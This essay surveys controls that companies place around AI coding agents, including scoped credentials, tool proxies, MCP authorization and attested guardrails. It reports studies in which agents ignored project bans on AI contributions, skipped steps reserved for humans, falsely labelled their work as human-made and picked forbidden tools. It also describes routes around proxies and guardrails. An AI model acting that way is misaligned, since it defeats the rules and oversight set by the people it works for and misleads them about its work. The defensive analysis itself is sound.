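How much a required review would change depends on how teams already review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public activity on GitHub. For 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the work; the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 per cent. The share of agent-written changes that joined a project with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, much the same as for human-written changes. A rule requiring a second person would have held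 up changes in both groups. The rule might not work as intended if the agent uploads from its own account, because the developer who started the agent could then count as the second person.

Reviewers also have more to read. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that define a company's servers, networks and access rights. The median pull request that had traces of an agent but didn't openly name one changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for the median human one. A busy colleague may approve a change that long without reading all of it.

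Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do outside the repository. The company could issue a credential that lets the agent deploy only the refund service and expires after 15 minutes. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated a similar arrangement for agents that pass work to sub-agents. When sub-agents shared one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated company. With credentials limited to the task, it could carry out an average of 1.5.

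The size of that reduction depends mostly on how large Dantuluri and Sundi made the simulated company, but the cap is useful because it doesn't grow with the number of systems. They work for a company that sells such controls. They also report that a stolen credential still works for anyone who can present the identity it belongs to. A permission tied to the developer's laptop might therefore work for any agent running there under the developer's account.

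### What the repository can't prevent

None of these controls can retrieve code that has already left the company. The agent needs a copy of the code to edit it, and once the copy is on the laptop, the agent's tools can send it elsewhere, whether or not the repository later accepts the change. Resource-side controls are much better at preventing unwanted changes than at controlling what happens to information people are allowed to read.

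A limit on reading can at least reduce the loss. If a database lets each employee retrieve only 50 customer records an hour, an agent running for ten hours can copy 500. Without the limit, it might copy all 200,000 in a morning. The limit would need exceptions for people who prepare large reports, and an agent working for one of them could copy far more.

The repository also can't prevent damage on the laptop. The agent could delete work that the developer hasn't uploaded, or read saved passwords. Preventing that requires a control on the laptop, such as a sandbox.

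Misuse within the user's own access rights is the hardest to prevent. Rose and colleagues give the example of a compromised employee who can still open the employee database because they have valid human resources credentials and a company computer. An agent working for that employee gets the same access. The company can narrow the employee's permissions, but not below what the job requires.

### Agents that ignore a project's rules

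Resource-side controls would matter less if agents followed a project's rules on their own. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they do. Many open-source projects, overwhelmed by AI-generated contributions, have written rules for agents. Some ban AI contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave certain steps to a human.

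The July 2026 study used 106 real issues from 49 repositories. Each issue tested one rule that its repository had already published. The researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent received the issue and a copy of the repository, and had to produce a code change and a pull request description. Software checked observable facts, such as whether a test had run, and a language model judged the rest using rubrics written by people.

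In some runs, the researchers added a reminder that the project had an AI policy, or quoted the rule in a file the agent loads automatically. In others, they let the agent finish, then told it in one message which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the submission.

| What the rule requires | Compliance without help, by agent | Compliance after the message, by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute where AI is banned | 0% for all four | 0% to 23% |
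| Leave a reserved step to a human | 0% for all four | 0% to 33% |
| Disclose AI use truthfully | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 90% to 100% |

Leaving out cases where the rule was in a file that loaded automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But ignorance doesn't explain the results on bans, because agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs when the file quoted the ban word for word. They withdrew in 13 of 117 runs after the message asking them to. GPT-5.5 never withdrew, although it was the most reliable at running checks.

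Yang and colleagues suggest that agents will add a step to their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing. That explanation is plausible but untested. The results on human approval come from only nine or ten runs per agent, and newer models may behave differently. The study also counted preparing a contribution as violating a ban, although nothing was sent to the real project and a developer could still have read the rule and decided not to submit.

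A project takes a large risk if it relies on the agent to obey a ban. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the control outside the agent, with an automated check that blocks the merge, a required human review, or a bot that closes AI-written pull requests.

The bot is the weakest of the three because it has to recognise AI-written work. In the study by Barrak and colleagues, for every pull request that openly named an agent, there were 2.6 that didn't name one but had traces of an agent in their commits. A bot could search for the same traces, but it would miss agents that left none. Some agents in the contribution-rules study also labelled their work falsely, by naming the wrong AI company or ticking a box stating that no AI was involved.

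Tests and human review apply to every change, so they don't depend on knowing who wrote it. Treating agents and humans alike may also have few drawbacks. When Barrak and colleagues paired agent and human changes from the same repositories, 10.4 per cent of the agent changes and 10.3 per cent of the human changes introduced at least one of six wasteful configuration patterns. The comparison didn't cover security flaws.

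### Tool servers that admit only the proxy

An ordinary resource-side control checks what a user may do, but not whether the request went through the company's own filter. A stricter design rejects requests that bypass the filter. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) shows why a company might want one. Uppala told three models which tools they were permitted to use and gave them tasks designed to tempt them into using others. They chose a forbidden tool in 4 to 37 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. The test forced them to pick a tool, which probably raised those rates. When a proxy between the agent and its tools hid the forbidden ones, the models could no longer choose them, so the rate fell to zero.

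Uppala compares this to a database that enforces its own limits on which rows each user can see. The comparison holds only if the agent can't reach the tools without going through the proxy.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that tool servers accept connections only from a proxy, which identifies itself with a certificate. A developer can still switch to another editor or a local model, but the new agent has to go through the proxy to use those tools. This is harder to avoid than a gateway that holds the company's key to a model provider, because a personal account with the provider gets around the gateway but doesn't give access to the company's customer database.

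The proxy compares each tool call with a mandate, a signed document that lists which tools an agent may use, within what limits, for how long and on whose behalf. A mandate could allow refunds of up to €100 automatically and require a person to confirm larger refunds of up to €1,000. The proxy refuses anything that no mandate covers. It records every decision in a log where each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that auditors can detect whether an entry was changed later.

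Racioppi says that agents can't bypass the proxy, but if the database behind a tool server also accepts the developer's password directly, an agent can connect that way instead. To prevent this, the company would have to close every such direct connection, including those that people without agents use every day.

Mandato is still unproven in practice. Racioppi calls it "a system under construction" and reports a plan for measuring delay and missing log entries, but no results. Many public tool servers also admit any client, not just a proxy. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55 per cent of which offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.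 The study did not cover servers on private company networks, which may be better protected.

A similar but less strict design is already in use. Under an extension to the Model Context Protocol called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a company's identity provider controls which applications can reach which tool servers. Atlassian says the aim is to let security teams define which approved applications can use which resources, and for which groups of staff. The protocol's project lists support in Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and VS Code, and in servers from seven companies, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

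InfoQ (2026) describes the rollout as partial, with Okta as the first identity provider. It also reports that the extension controls connections, not individual actions, so an approved agent could still delete the wrong project. A company would have to confirm that each server refuses ordinary sign-ins, since an unapproved agent could otherwise connect that way.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A resource could instead ask for evidence that a request had passed a safety check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that produces such evidence for people who chat with somebody else's agent. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program is running. The process has four steps:

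1. The agent's developer loads a public guardrail program into the protected area, which computes a fingerprint of the code.
2. The developer adds the private agent, and the guardrail checks what goes in and out.
3. The platform signs a statement containing the code's fingerprint and another fingerprint computed from the user's message and the agent's response.
4. The user checks the signature and compares both fingerprints with the public code and the messages.

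The checks detected every simulated case in which someone changed the guardrail, the signed statement or the response. Responses took 34 per cent longer on average. The server cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, though a company service may be able to afford that.

The proof shows only that a particular program ran, not that the agent was safe. One guardrail in the tests caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a response it wrongly approved would still have a valid proof. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent to fool it. The user also has to trust the cloud company that signs the statement and any outside model service the agent calls.

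Employers face another gap, because a valid proof for one agent doesn't cover a second agent running on the same employee's laptop. To close that gap, the company's systems would have to refuse every request without a proof, which Jin and colleagues didn't test. They demonstrated their own system with an OpenClaw agent on the messaging service Telegram, which shows that it can work but not that companies have adopted it.

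### Requests without reasons

Resource-side controls are limited because a database receives a query but not the conversation that led to it. A request for 50 customer records looks the same whether an employee is answering complaints or preparing to paste the records into an unapproved chatbot. Mandato can attach a declared purpose to each request, which may help an auditor later but doesn't prove what the person intended.

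The systems an agent acts on can enforce some rules more reliably than others. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies. A system can easily enforce a rule that only approved suppliers receive orders, or that a person must approve purchases above €5,000, because the supplier and the price are in the request. It can't reliably enforce a rule that the agent rank suppliers fairly. For that rule, Koch relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

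The resource also cannot enforce rules about what people may put in a prompt. The company can still filter prompts at a gateway or in the harness for users who cooperate, while the resource's own limits apply to everyone. Dantuluri and Sundi likewise treat content filters as a complement to limits on authority.

A company could also give people a reason to stay on the approved route. Its database might let any signed-in employee see customer records with the names and addresses hidden, but release the full records only to requests that come through the company's proxy. A developer who opened another agent could still do a lot of ordinary work, but would have to return to the proxy for the full records. This would take more effort to set up than a single filter, because the company would have to decide which fields are sensitive in every system it wants to protect.
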